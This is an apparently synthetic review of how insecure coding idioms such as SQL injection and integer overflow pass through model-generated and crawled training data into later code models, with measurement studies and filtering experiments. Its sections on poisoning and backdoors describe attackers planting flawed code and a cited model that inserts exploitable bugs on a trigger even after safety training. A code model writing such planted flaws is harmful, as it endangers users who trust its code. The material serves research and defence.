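# Insecure code patterns in model-generated training data

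## How a flaw can pass from one code model to the next

Code models are language models that write computer programs. Their developers train them on large collections of existing code, which until recently came almost entirely from people. Models now write a growing part of it. Some developers use a model to generate training data. Programmers also publish code that a coding assistant wrote for them, and developers later collect it from the public web to train new models. Either way, a security weakness in one model's code can end up in the next model's training data.

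A vulnerability is a fault in a program that an attacker can exploit. Many vulnerabilities come from insecure idioms, which are common ways of writing code that tend to create vulnerabilities. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public list of types of software weakness, which researchers cite by number.

### A database lookup written two ways

Suppose someone asks a model for a Python function that finds a user by name in a database. The database takes its instructions, or queries, in a language called SQL. Here are two possible answers:

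```python
# Version A: pastes the user's text into the query
def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT id, role FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchone()

# Version B: passes the user's text as a parameter
def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT id, role FROM users WHERE name = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (name,)).fetchone()
```

For the name `alice`, both versions return Alice's row. The difference appears when a visitor types `' OR 'a'='a` into the name field. Version A then sends the database this query:

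```sql
SELECT id, role FROM users WHERE name = '' OR 'a'='a'
```

Since 'a' always equals 'a', every row matches, and version A returns the first user in the table, who may well be an administrator. Version B looks for a user with that whole string as a name and finds none. The attack on version A is SQL injection (CWE-89).

Escaping the quotation marks in the user's text is a popular but partial fix, because it works only where the query expects text. *SeQLean* (2026), a paper on verifying SQL queries with the proof assistant Lean, includes a lookup by number in which the attacker enters `7 OR 1 = 1`, which has no quotation mark to escape. Pasting values into SQL also occurs in current software. Two features of the application NocoBase did this, and the repair described in *AuraForge* (2026) put placeholders in the query and passed the values separately, as version B does.

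A functional test checks that a program does its job, and a security test checks that it withstands an attack. Version A passes any functional test that uses names like `alice`. It would crash on `O'Brien`, because the apostrophe ends the quoted text early, so a functional test that happens to use such a name can expose the flaw. Security tests are harder to write well. The human-written tests for the NocoBase repair checked the text of the SQL, and four other repairs that also stopped the attack failed them. All four passed tests that ran a hostile input and checked the result.

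A scanner is a tool that searches a program for flaws without running it, a method called static analysis. In version A, a scanner can flag the plus signs that join a visitor's text to a query.

### From request to training example

A synthetic code corpus is a set of programs written by one model, the teacher, and used to train another, the student. The builders collect requests, have the teacher answer them, filter the answers and train the student on what remains.

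*OpenCodeInstruct* (Ahmad, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of this type built at NVIDIA. The team took Python functions from a public code collection and had a model invent a programming task from each one, which gave 1.43 million tasks, then added 25,443 competition problems. A model altered and combined the tasks into nearly nine million requests, of which about five million remained after cleaning. The original functions served only as inspiration, and the team discarded the solutions that came with the invented tasks. A pasted query in someone's old Python file could therefore influence which requests the corpus contained, but it could not pass directly into the answers.

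Other pipelines do offer a direct way for a flaw to be passed on. For *CodeAlchemy*, a corpus of more than 500 billion tokens, Gupta, Prasad and Panda (2026) had a model rewrite 45.7 million public source files. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or a bracket. The improvements they list include unit tests, documentation and adherence to style guides. If the original file held version A, the rewritten file may still hold version A in a tidier form.

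The teacher then answers the requests. In OpenCodeInstruct, a single model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, wrote the solutions to all five million. Before any filtering, the corpus therefore contains lookups in the style of version A as often as this model writes them.

Execution-based filtering then keeps only the generated programs that run, or that pass tests. *Personalised Distillation* (Chen, Saha and colleagues, 2023) formally describes the standard procedure, which is to ask the teacher for a solution, run it against its tests, drop the failures and train the student on the rest. Filtering reduced the paper's 20,000 tasks to 10,172. The teacher supplied five inputs for each function, and the team ran the teacher's own code on them to get the expected outputs, so a program passed if it produced an output on all five. Version A would therefore pass if the five inputs were ordinary names.

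When there are several candidate answers per request, their order also matters. In *Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks* (2025), the teacher writes three solutions, each with its own tests, and the pipeline keeps the first solution that passes. If version A comes first and passes, the pipeline does not consider version B.

Some builders filter lightly, or filter only part of their data. In *Magicoder*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) deliberately kept incomplete solutions among their 75,000 examples because they thought a student model could still learn from them. Gupta and colleagues ran their question-and-answer programs in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, which removed about 28% of them. Those programs and a set of execution records make up only about 20 billion of the corpus's 500 billion tokens, so running the code checked about 4% of the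 corpus. For the much larger set of developer tasks, a model graded the requests but not the answers.

Ahmad and colleagues gave builders a reason not to worry much about solutions that fail tests. They had the teacher model write ten tests per solution, ran them, recorded the pass rate, and kept every solution. They then trained the same small model on different selections of 500,000 examples and evaluated it on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python problems that tests functionality but not security. The model solved 83.1% of the problems after training on solutions that passed every test, 82.9% after training on a random selection, and 80.0% after training on solutions that failed every test.

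In the last step, the student trains on the surviving text. Sequence distillation raises the probability that the student assigns to each next token in the teacher's answers, treating all tokens alike. The vulnerability in version A is in a few characters after `name =`, and training pushes the student toward those characters as strongly as toward the correct table name.

Logit distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Suppose the teacher assigns 10% to the quotation mark that leads to the unsafe, pasted query and 90% to the question mark that leads to the safe one. The student learns the 10% even from an answer in which the teacher wrote the safe version, so filtering out every copy of the unsafe version would not prevent it. Stored corpora usually contain text without probabilities, so their users can only use sequence distillation.

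### The unplanned route through public code

A model's code can reach a later model even if nobody deliberately collects it for training. A programmer asks an assistant for the lookup function, receives version A, sees that it works and publishes the project on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) describes how code from GitHub then enters the next training corpus, so the next model learns from the output of earlier ones.

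*The Stack v3*, released in 2026, details how Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, collected code for training. The company downloaded 224 million public repositories (project folders) in a crawl that ended on August 7, 2025. It then removed files with restrictive licences, near-duplicates, files with very long lines and automatically generated files, and replaced detected passwords and keys with placeholders. The resulting training edition contains about 4.9 trillion tokens. The documented pipeline does not run the code or scan it for vulnerabilities, and Hugging Face warns that the data may contain malicious code.

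Two of these filters affect flaws by accident. Removing near-duplicates reduces many copies of an insecure file to one, but it does little about an insecure three-line lookup repeated in a thousand different files. Redacting a password removes the secret but leaves the insecure pattern of writing secrets into source code.

The crawl date affects how much AI-written code such a collection holds. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found traces of coding agents (AI systems that write and edit code with some independence) in about 72% of projects created after late August 2025, against 26% of older ones. The median share of AI-assisted commits (saved changes) was close to 30% in the newer projects and 10% in the older ones. The Stack v3 crawl finished just before those newer projects began. Current commercial models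 are trained on more recent data. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists stated training cutoffs of June 2026 for Anthropic's latest models and for the pretraining of xAI's Grok 4.7.

Anyone collecting training data who wanted to leave out AI-written code would struggle to find it. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, combined several detection methods and found 850,157 commits by Anthropic's agent Claude Code in one snapshot of public repositories. Searching only for the agent's own account, a common method, found 28,154. Even the larger number is a minimum, because AI assistants often leave no trace.

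On this route, people also edit the model's code before publishing it. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) studied the 1,000 top GitHub repositories and code changes tied to known vulnerabilities. It found that human editors often acted as the security check on AI-written changes, and that flaws lasted longer where review was shallow. A single training run can include code from both routes. The code corpus of *daVinci-LLM* (2026) combines crawled repositories that have at least ten GitHub stars and code that a model wrote for training.

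### Habits, planted flaws and backdoors

Version A can get into a corpus by accident. The teacher learned from public code in which pasted queries were common, so it sometimes writes them. The same study found near-identical insecure templates in unrelated projects, which its researchers attribute to the projects' use of the same models.

The lookup is a clear example of such a habit, but probably no longer a typical one. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (Rashidi, 2026) compared nine open models' code for security-sensitive tasks with human answers from Stack Overflow. On database tasks, 12% of the human answers built SQL by joining strings, and none of the models' answers did. The models used parameters in 88% of their answers, compared with 50% of the human ones, though the human sample was small, with eight answers for the Python task. The models did worse when the task was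 to run a system command containing a user's text. In that task, 42% of their answers used a setting that can let an attacker add commands, compared with 14% of the human answers, but there were only twelve model answers and seven human ones.

An attacker can also deliberately place harmful examples in training data, which is called poisoning. For example, an attacker might publish thousands of useful-looking database functions in the style of version A, so that a model trained on them gives version A to everyone who asks for a lookup. *Poison with Style* (2026) describes an attack in which the model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct writes working programs with chosen weaknesses. Automatic checks remove programs with syntax errors or undefined variables, and the scanner CodeQL checks for the intended weakness.

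A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input, called the trigger. For example, a model might write one version of a piece of code for almost everyone and another only when the request mentions a certain company. Researchers measure a planted behaviour by its attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which it appears. For a backdoor, those inputs have to include the trigger, because without it the model's code can look normal. Later training may not remove the behaviour. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model that inserted exploitable bugs on a trigger kept doing so after safety training.

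### Counting the flawed answers

Simple accounting connects the teacher's behaviour to the contents of the corpus. For each kind of request, multiply how often it occurs by how often the teacher answers it with the flaw and by how often the flawed answer passes the filter. Add up the results over all requests, then divide by the same sum over all answers, flawed or not:

```
         Σ f(r) · w(r) · p(r)
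F = ―――――――――――――――――――――――――――――――――――――――――――
     Σ f(r) · [ w(r) · p(r) + (1 − w(r)) · q(r) ]
```

F is the flawed share of the final corpus, and f(r) is the share of requests of kind r. The teacher writes the flaw in a fraction w(r) of its answers to those requests. The filter passes a fraction p(r) of the flawed answers and a fraction q(r) of the others.

In a hypothetical example, database lookups make up 2% of requests, the teacher writes version A for a tenth of them, no other request produces the flaw, and every answer passes the filter at the same rate. The pass rate then cancels out and F is 0.2%, or 10,000 programs in a corpus of five million. Among lookups alone the share is 10%, so a student that imitates its data closely would write version A for about 10% of lookup requests. The gap between the two shares is widest for backdoors, whose triggers are rare by design. A filter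 that passes both versions of the lookup equally but rejects more of the other answers raises F.

The formula also covers the unplanned route if the requests are those that programmers make and the filter includes the programmers' own review, their decision to publish and the crawler's rules. On either route, the flaw reaches the next model only if four conditions are met.

| Link | In the lookup example | What would break it |
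|---|---|---|
| The teacher writes the flaw | The teacher answers with version A | The teacher always uses a parameter |
| The flaw enters the corpus | Builders collect the request and its answer, or a programmer publishes the code and a crawler picks it up | No one asks for lookups, or a reviewer rewrites the function |
| It survives the filter | Version A passes tests that use ordinary names | A security test or a scanner rejects it |
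| The student learns it | The student writes version A for new lookup requests | Safe examples elsewhere in its training outweigh the flawed ones |

The formula covers only the first three links, because the number of flawed programs in a corpus does not determine what the student will write. The fourth link is also the hardest to observe. Students usually start from a model already trained on a great deal of human code, including pasted queries, so a student that writes version A may have learned it before it saw the teacher's answers. Separating the two sources requires training a second copy of the same student in the same way on answers without the flaw.

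## Measurements of insecure code in model output, public repositories and training sets

Researchers have looked for security flaws in model-written programs, published code and training sets. The rates they report range from more than half of all programs to about one file in 4,400, mostly because the teams differed in what they counted and how.

### Programs that models write on request

In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) gave seven widely used models the same 500 requests and searched the 3,500 resulting programs for flaws. The requests covered five areas where mistakes are common: memory allocation, integer arithmetic, password handling, cryptography and outside input. One request was for a C function that reads n integers and returns them in newly allocated memory.

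The two researchers, who founded the company Cobalt AI, used their own tool, COBALT. It first looks for suspicious patterns. For some of these it then writes the condition for an error as a formula and passes it to Z3, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. All seven models produced lines like this one:

```c
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

The line reserves memory for n four-byte integers. If the program calculates sizes with 32-bit numbers, any result of 2³² or more wraps around, starting again from zero. For n = 2³⁰ + 1, the product is 2³² + 4, which wraps to 4. The program then reserves room for one integer but writes more than a billion, overwriting other data in memory.

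COBALT flagged 55.8% of the programs. For 1,055 of them, about 30% of all the programs, Z3 found a value that triggers the flaw. The flagged share ranged from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o, and from 25% for cryptography to 87% for integer arithmetic. Blain and Noiseux tried to exploit seven of the findings and succeeded with six, including an SQL injection that retrieved every record from a test database.

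The published formula behind Z3's proofs treats sizes as 32-bit numbers. Most servers and desktop computers now use 64-bit sizes, and the product above does not wrap in 64-bit arithmetic, so the figures for integers and memory may overstate the danger on an ordinary server.

In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues tested model-written code by running it instead of reading it. They gave 32 models 119 short programming tasks in five languages and collected 100 attempts per model at each task, or 380,800 programs in total. Every task has a functional test and a security test that runs the program on a hostile input. The models come from Google, OpenAI and five Chinese developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The team compared three successive releases from each developer, the latest from August 2026.

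For each developer's newest main models, between 13% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 28% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of answers worked but failed the security test. Execution-based filtering keeps such answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's code passed the functional tests 94% of the time, so if a builder kept only its passing programs for these tasks, about 30% of the resulting set would be insecure.

Every developer's models became more secure over time, but unevenly. OpenAI's share of working but insecure answers fell by about 17 percentage points between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol. Google's share hardly changed, because its models improved at writing working code about as fast as they improved at writing secure code.

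Log injection (CWE-117) and HTTP response splitting (CWE-113) stayed close to the maximum in nearly every model. In log injection, the models wrote a visitor's message into a log with a line such as `f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}"` and did not remove line breaks, so a visitor can add a false log entry by sending a message that contains a line break. HTTP response splitting is the same mistake in the headers that a web server sends to a browser. Only OpenAI's models improved on response splitting. More than half of GPT-5's working answers were secure, but GPT-5.6 Sol lost part of that gain. Switching to another teacher model, or mixing answers from several, would do little to reduce these two weaknesses in a training corpus.

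Newer models produced some other weaknesses less often. Server-side request forgery (CWE-918), in which a visitor makes a server fetch an address the visitor chooses, became rarer in every family. Cross-site scripting (CWE-79), which lets a visitor plant a script in a web page, fell to zero in OpenAI's main model but stayed at the maximum in Qwen's models.

Some weaknesses came back in newer models. On one text-search task, older models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek used a plain search. The newest ones treat the caller's search term as a regular expression, a small pattern language in which a crafted pattern can tie up the processor (CWE-400). Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost stopped writing integer overflows, but Gemini 3.1 Pro writes them at the highest rate of any of the newest models. Qwen 3 Coder, which is specialised for code, did clearly worse than the Qwen models before and after it on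 six of the 16 most troublesome weaknesses. A builder who moves to a newer or more specialised teacher may therefore bring back a flaw that the old teacher had stopped writing.

### Files that programmers credit to AI tools

These tests measure models on tasks that researchers chose, whereas Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, studied code that people had published. In February 2024 they searched GitHub for files containing phrases such as "by ChatGPT" or "using GitHub Copilot". They got 82,413 hits and kept 7,703 after removing duplicates, documents and programs in languages other than Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. About nine in ten of the remaining files credited ChatGPT.

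They then dropped 586 files in which the phrase appeared outside a comment, often because "from" was part of an import statement. The scanner CodeQL found at least one weakness with a CWE number in 861 of the remaining 7,117 files, or 12.1%. The rate was 16% to 19% for Python, about 9% for JavaScript and 3% to 7% for TypeScript.

The 12.1% may include flaws the programmers wrote themselves, because Schreiber and Tippe counted everything below the comment crediting an AI tool as AI-written. In half of the flawed files, the first flaw was more than 43 lines below that comment. They also suspect that people who credit a tool in a comment are often students or beginners. They scanned no comparable human-written files, so the 12.1% is not enough to tell whether the AI tools made the code worse. The files date from the first fifteen months of ChatGPT, and current models may write different flaws.

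### Why the rates differ so much

The measured rate of insecure code depends heavily on the requests. *SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had a model write ordinary-looking coding requests around known weaknesses, then kept only those that had already produced a flaw. On 250 of these requests, leading models wrote flawed code 23% of the time, even when told to write secure code and given a description of the weaknesses to avoid. In 12.7% of cases, the code was flawed but still passed its functional tests.

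These rates correspond to w(r) in the previous section's formula, measured only on requests where a security flaw is possible. Most requests in a corpus don't allow for one, so the corpus's share of flawed examples is usually far lower than the teacher's failure rate on a security benchmark.

The choice of detector can matter even more. Blain and Noiseux ran two popular scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, on 250 programs from an earlier round of their study. Together the scanners flagged 7.6% of the programs, while COBALT flagged 64.8%. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a similar gap. When the team behind the SecurityEval benchmark examined code written by GitHub Copilot, CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of the samples and human reviewers found it in 74%. A later section explains what scanners miss. Scanners can also report too much. Some of the weaknesses that CodeQL found in ChatGPT's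 Python files were files or connections left open, which is usually untidy rather than dangerous.

Comparisons between models also depend on how the weakness rate is calculated. Schreiber and Tippe report one weakness per 1,739 lines in Copilot's Python code and one per 399 lines in ChatGPT's, which makes Copilot look four times safer. Dividing their total lines by their total weaknesses reverses the order, giving about one per 163 lines for Copilot and one per 229 for ChatGPT. The two methods probably differ in how much weight they give to a few long files.

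| Study | What it counted | Detector | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blain and Noiseux | 3,500 programs from seven models, written for 500 risky requests | COBALT: patterns, plus a solver for some | 55.8% of programs |
| Einstein and colleagues | Answers to 250 requests that had already provoked flaws | Semgrep | 23% of answers |
| Santos de Moura and colleagues | 380,800 programs from 32 models, written for 119 tasks | A hostile input run against each program | 13% to 28% of answers from each developer's newest main model work but are insecure |
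| Schreiber and Tippe | 7,117 GitHub files that credit an AI tool | CodeQL | 12.1% of files |

### The AI-written share of new public code

How much of this code reaches the next training set depends partly on how much of it people publish. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports traces of AI tools in 16.8% of the pull requests (proposed changes to a project) submitted to 1,152 public repositories in the second quarter of 2026. Pull requests with such traces contained 20.6% of the lines that projects accepted, up from 11.1% in the first quarter.

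This is again a minimum, because the method does not detect code copied from a chatbot or accepted as an editor suggestion. The sample also consists of repositories with regular contributors, and new projects probably contain more AI-written code, as Robbes and colleagues found.

*Who is using AI to code?* (2025), by Daniotti and colleagues, used a different method and gives a higher figure for an earlier date. It estimated the AI share of Python functions on GitHub from the work of 170,000 developers. According to the summary in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), AI wrote about 29% to 30% of the functions from contributors in the United States by the end of 2024. The lower figure from the 2026 study does not conflict with this estimate, because that study counts only visible traces of AI use and covers all languages. AI commits rise sharply from the middle of 2025 in the dataset for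 *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), which holds 302,600 commits by five AI assistants in 6,299 repositories.

Multiplying the AI share by Schreiber and Tippe's flaw rate would not reliably estimate how much new code is both AI-generated and flawed. The AI share is based on lines from 2026 and the flaw rate on files from early 2024, and the tools have changed in between. The AI share of a training set is also smaller than that of new code, because a crawl collects code from many earlier years.

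### Flaws inside training sets

Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, searched for known vulnerabilities in The Stack v2, an earlier edition of the Hugging Face collection described in the previous section. Most of the code in that edition predates AI assistants. They looked up each file's digital fingerprint in World of Code, an archive of the history of nearly all public repositories, instead of running a scanner. They counted a file as vulnerable if a later commit changed that exact version and the commit message mentioned a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities found in particular products (a CWE number, by contrast, identifies a type of weakness).

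The cleaned edition of The Stack v2 has about 87 million files. Newer versions of 19,944 of them fixed known vulnerabilities, and the fixes named 6,947 different CVEs. The median update to files in the dataset was made in June 2020, about four years before the dataset was released, so its makers could have used many of the repaired versions.

The vulnerable files make up about 0.023% of the cleaned set. That is some 500 times lower than the rate for AI-credited files on GitHub, but the comparison means little because the method finds a flaw only if someone discovered it, registered it as a CVE, fixed it and named it in the commit message. Few people register a CVE for a flaw in a student's project. About 58% of the files in the full collection never changed after their creation, so a search for fixes cannot find anything in them. The count may also be too high in places, because programmers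 who fix a vulnerability often edit other files at the same time, and Jahanshahi and Mockus counted those too.

A separate scan of CodeSearchNet, an older collection of human-written functions, formed part of a training experiment that the next section describes.

There is even less evidence on synthetic code corpora. There seems to be no published security scan of three of the best-known ones: CodeAlpaca, a set of tasks and answers that an OpenAI model wrote; Evol-Instruct, whose makers had a model turn simple tasks into harder ones; and OSS-Instruct, the method behind the Magicoder examples of Wei and colleagues. No scan is known for OpenCodeInstruct or the corpora that followed it either, though these newer sets have attracted less scrutiny and an obscure scan could exist.

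The closest related work is *ProSec* (2024), which took coding requests from the public dataset Infinity-Instruct and used a static analyser to help build new training data on security. Its goal was not to measure how many flaws the original dataset contained.

This is an odd gap, since the corpora are public and scanners are free. Researchers now have to guess F, the flawed share of a corpus, from the teacher's behaviour on benchmarks, but even a CodeQL scan would give a lower bound. If the corpus builders also published the answers their filters removed, scanning those too would show whether filtering raised or lowered F.

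### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive terms

A scan of a whole corpus would miss much of the danger if a teacher model wrote flawed code only in certain contexts. The security company CrowdStrike reports a possible case in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). Its researchers gave DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China, 50 coding tasks and added a few words about the customer that were irrelevant to the task, such as "for a financial institution" or "based in Tibet". They tried 121 combinations of words and sent each prompt five times. Another language model graded each answer for security from 1 to 5. In a sample of 85 answers, it agreed with a human grader 91% of the time on whether the code was vulnerable.

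R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when prompts had no added words, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this rise of eight percentage points as an increase of almost 50%. With five attempts at each of 50 tasks, 27.2% is 68 answers out of 250, compared with about 48 without the added words if the baseline was the same size. A difference that large would arise by chance in roughly one in thirty comparisons, and CrowdStrike made about 120 without describing any correction for this. The words with significant effects did include mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and the religious movement Falun Gong, which the Chinese government treats as sensitive, and this supports the company's case.

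CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Communist Party's line may have given certain words negative associations, which then affected its code. If so, the flaw would be unintended and depend on context.

CrowdStrike also tested one of the smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. It started from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Its results largely matched R1's, and its biases were often more extreme. Of the studies that count insecure code, this one comes closest to observing a flaw pass from one model to another trained on its answers.

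It falls short because CrowdStrike published no figures for how the trigger words changed the student's code and did not report whether the Llama model showed the same pattern before DeepSeek trained it on R1's answers. DeepSeek has not released those answers, so nobody outside the company can check whether they included coding tasks that mention Tibet or Falun Gong. If they included none, the pattern must have reached the student in some less direct way, or the student already had it.

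An outside attempt to reproduce CrowdStrike's main result failed. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by the forum user gersonkroiz, describes four approaches, none of which showed a noticeable difference. The first followed CrowdStrike's method with two of its triggers, 20 tasks and five attempts per task. The others replaced the grades with yes-or-no questions, tested R1's general coding ability, and used 282 samples from a benchmark that relies on static analysis.

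The failed replication weakens CrowdStrike's finding but does not overturn it. With a hundred answers per condition, the replication had only about a one in four chance of detecting an effect as small as CrowdStrike's. Its grader also rated 85% of R1's ordinary answers as vulnerable, which left little room for a trigger to raise the rate. gersonkroiz adds that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design and that the replication team had no background in security.

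*What's in America's Code?*, a related 2026 study by the consulting firm Booz Allen, tested four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6. One Chinese model produced 130% more vulnerabilities when the prompt mentioned a US federal agency, two others showed smaller increases, and Claude's code did not get worse. But only 1,016 of the 3,389 runs received a vulnerability score, mainly because models refused many of the tasks. Some of the customer descriptions also promised a security review while the neutral one did not, so those prompts differed in more than the customer's identity. The study includes no student models and concerns a different kind of trigger.

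### From a count to a cause

Finding many pasted queries in a corpus and then finding them in the output of a model trained on it would suggest that the corpus caused them, but the match could have other explanations.

Blain and Noiseux give the usual explanation for the unguarded `malloc` line, arguing that most C code on the internet lacks the check, so the models learned to leave it out. As evidence, they note that telling five models to write secure code lowered the overall flaw rate only from 64.8% to 60.8%, and hardly changed the rate for memory allocation. That fits their explanation, but they did not examine any training data. When shown their own flawed programs, the same models recognised the flaw in 70 of 89 cases. Training had therefore also given them some grasp of the safe version, and the number of unsafe examples does not explain why they write the unsafe one.

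Programming tools also affect the rate of insecure code. When Santos de Moura and colleagues asked models for code that checks a digital signature (CWE-347), 73% of the working Go programs were insecure, compared with only 4% of the working Python programs. The insecure Go programs verified the signature but accepted any of several signing algorithms. The Python library requires the programmer to name one, so almost every model did. This requirement accounts for most of the difference, which someone who looked only at the output might attribute to cleaner Python training data.

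Jahanshahi and Mockus acknowledge that direct evidence linking flaws in a dataset to flaws in a model's output was lacking when they wrote. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in the wider literature in *Bridging Generation and Training*. They reviewed 114 papers on the quality of training data and generated code and grouped the reported links between the two into 12 families. Few of the studies changed one property of the data while holding the model and prompts fixed. Most developers also do not disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot trace flawed answers from many widely used models back to any training example.

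## Controlled experiments on training with insecure code

To find out whether flawed training code causes flawed output, researchers need the matched pair described earlier, two copies of one model trained alike except for the flaws. The published experiments approximate this design to varying degrees. Most use code written by people instead of a teacher model, so they test only whether a student model learns flaws from its training data.

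### Removing flagged functions from the training data

In a small experiment, Xia and Alalfi (*Taught by the Flawed*, 2025) used Bandit to scan a quarter of the Python functions in CodeSearchNet, an older collection of human-written code. Bandit flagged 6,965 of 113,811 functions, or about 6%, fewer than the 10% to 15% they had expected. The findings included hard-coded passwords, SQL queries built from strings, and web requests without a timeout. They then trained two copies of CodeT5, a code model from 2021, one on all the functions and the other on the 106,846 that Bandit had not flagged.

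Xia and Alalfi tested both copies with five short requests that invite security mistakes: encrypt a string, look up a user in a database, run a shell command, evaluate an expression and load data from a file. On three of the five, neither copy wrote code that could be judged. On the shell command task, the copy trained on everything repeated the same two lines and never ran a command. On the file task, both copies used JSON, a safe data format, instead of Python's pickle format, which can run hidden code when a program loads it.

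The copies differed only on the database lookup. The copy trained on all the functions pasted the username into the query, like version A in the first section. The copy trained on filtered functions used placeholders, like version B, but it repeated the username condition many times, and the query would have needed repairs to work.

Xia and Alalfi call this "weak but supporting evidence", and it consists of one difference on one request. They asked every question three times, but each copy gave the same answer each time, so the repeats added no information. They also trained each copy only once, and copies trained on identical data can behave differently, so the difference could be due to chance. The limits they list include the short training, the small share of CodeSearchNet they used, and their removal of code comments, which CodeT5 had been trained to use.

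Xia and Alalfi filtered only the data for the last stage of CodeT5's training. Its developers had already pretrained it on CodeSearchNet, so the filtered copy had probably been trained on many of the functions that the filter removed.

Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, asked the same question with almost forty times as much data. They trained two copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model to write a Python function from its description and opening line. The first copy trained on 4.4 million documented functions from the first edition of The Stack, the Hugging Face collection. The second trained on the same set after the team removed 219,723 functions (5%) that Semgrep had flagged using 686 rules, and another 37,253 that it found were not valid Python.

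The team then had both copies, and the model before this training, write the same 551,641 held-out functions, and checked the results with Semgrep.

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | Trained on all functions | Trained on filtered functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with at least one finding | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Findings of all kinds | 62,715 | 73,251 | 22,466 |
| Security findings (calculated from the published shares) | about 5,150 | about 5,030 | about 2,760 |
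| HumanEval problems solved | 39% | 51% | 50% |

Filtering cut the share of functions with a finding by more than half and barely reduced the model's ability. The team trained each copy only once, but a difference this large across half a million functions is unlikely to come from chance variation between training runs.

Most of the findings have little to do with security, because Semgrep also reports untidy or fragile code, such as a file opened without specifying its text encoding. Security findings fell by about 45%, while the other findings combined fell by about 71%. The filtered copy was fine-tuned only on functions with no Semgrep findings, so its remaining roughly 2,760 security findings probably come from pretraining, in which DeepSeek-Coder was trained on two trillion tokens, most of them code.

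The numbers before fine-tuning also affect how to read the result. Training on everything, flaws included, left the count of security findings about where it had been. Training on the filtered functions lowered it. About 1% of the training functions had a security finding, and at most 0.9% of the functions written by the copy trained on them did. That is roughly what one would expect of a student that imitates its data closely, but the untuned model was already writing flaws at a similar rate. (The comparison with the untuned model is rough, because about 15% of its functions were not valid Python, twice the rate of the fine-tuned copies.)

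The mix of problems in the trained model's output differed from the mix in its training data. Breaches of good practice made up about 53% of the problems in the training functions but only 25% of those in the output of the copy trained on all of the functions. Maintainability problems made up 65% of the problems in that copy's output, mostly method names missing the parentheses needed to call them and `if` statements whose two branches do the same thing. The number of flaws of each type in a corpus is therefore a poor predictor of how often a model trained on it will write that type.

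The experiment used Semgrep both to select which functions to remove and to check the output. Flaws that Semgrep cannot detect stayed in both training sets and were not counted in either copy's code. The results show that removing detectable flaws from the training data reduces detectable flaws in the output, but the experiment did not measure the effect on other flaws.

Deleting flawed functions from the training data also removes examples of the tasks they perform. The most common security finding was unsafe loading of untrusted data (CWE-502), which accounted for about a quarter of the functions with security problems. Removing those functions removes many examples of loading data, so the model trained on the filtered data may write fewer unsafe loaders partly because it has learned less about loading. A better comparison would replace each flawed function with a repaired version. Improta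 and colleagues also removed every kind of flagged function at once, and only a fifth of them had security problems, so the drop in security findings may come partly from removing the others.

### Training only on vulnerable functions

Researchers can instead train a model only on vulnerable code. *Poison with Style* is mainly about an attack in which the formatting of a programmer's code triggers planted flaws, but its appendix contains this simpler experiment. The team ran CodeQL over six million scripts from The Stack and collected those it flagged. They removed the vulnerable function from each script and fine-tuned a model to write it back, given the rest of the file. To test the model, they removed a function from scripts that CodeQL classified as safe, asked the model to complete them, and scanned the results.

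| Weakness | Flawed completions before | Flawed completions after |
|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation (CWE-20) | 3.4% | 38.2% |
| Path traversal (CWE-22), which lets a visitor reach files outside the intended folder | 3.5% | 14.2% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 3.2% | no result |
| Operating-system command injection (CWE-78) | 0.0% | no result |

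The team had too few vulnerable scripts to train a model on command injection, and does not explain why the SQL figure is missing. The shortage is surprising, because command injection was among the five most common security problems that Semgrep found in the functions Improta and colleagues took from the same collection. Semgrep matches patterns in the text of a program, while CodeQL also analyses what the program does with its data, so Semgrep would probably flag many commands that CodeQL did not.

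The table doesn't include the model's name, and the text beside it gives the rates before fine-tuning as under 2%, although three of the five rates in the table are above 3%. The table's figures are close to those the same paper reports for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on scripts selected because they involve each weakness, so they are probably for that model and those scripts. The "under 2%" may refer to randomly chosen scripts, on which that model's rate was 0.3% or lower.

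The team was disappointed with the result because they wanted a model that reliably writes flaws on demand. They blamed the small number of vulnerable public scripts and how varied those scripts were. But an elevenfold rise in CWE-20 is a large effect when the question is whether flaws pass from data to model. Human programmers introduced the flaws in most or all of these functions by accident, and no attacker chose the functions to be persuasive.

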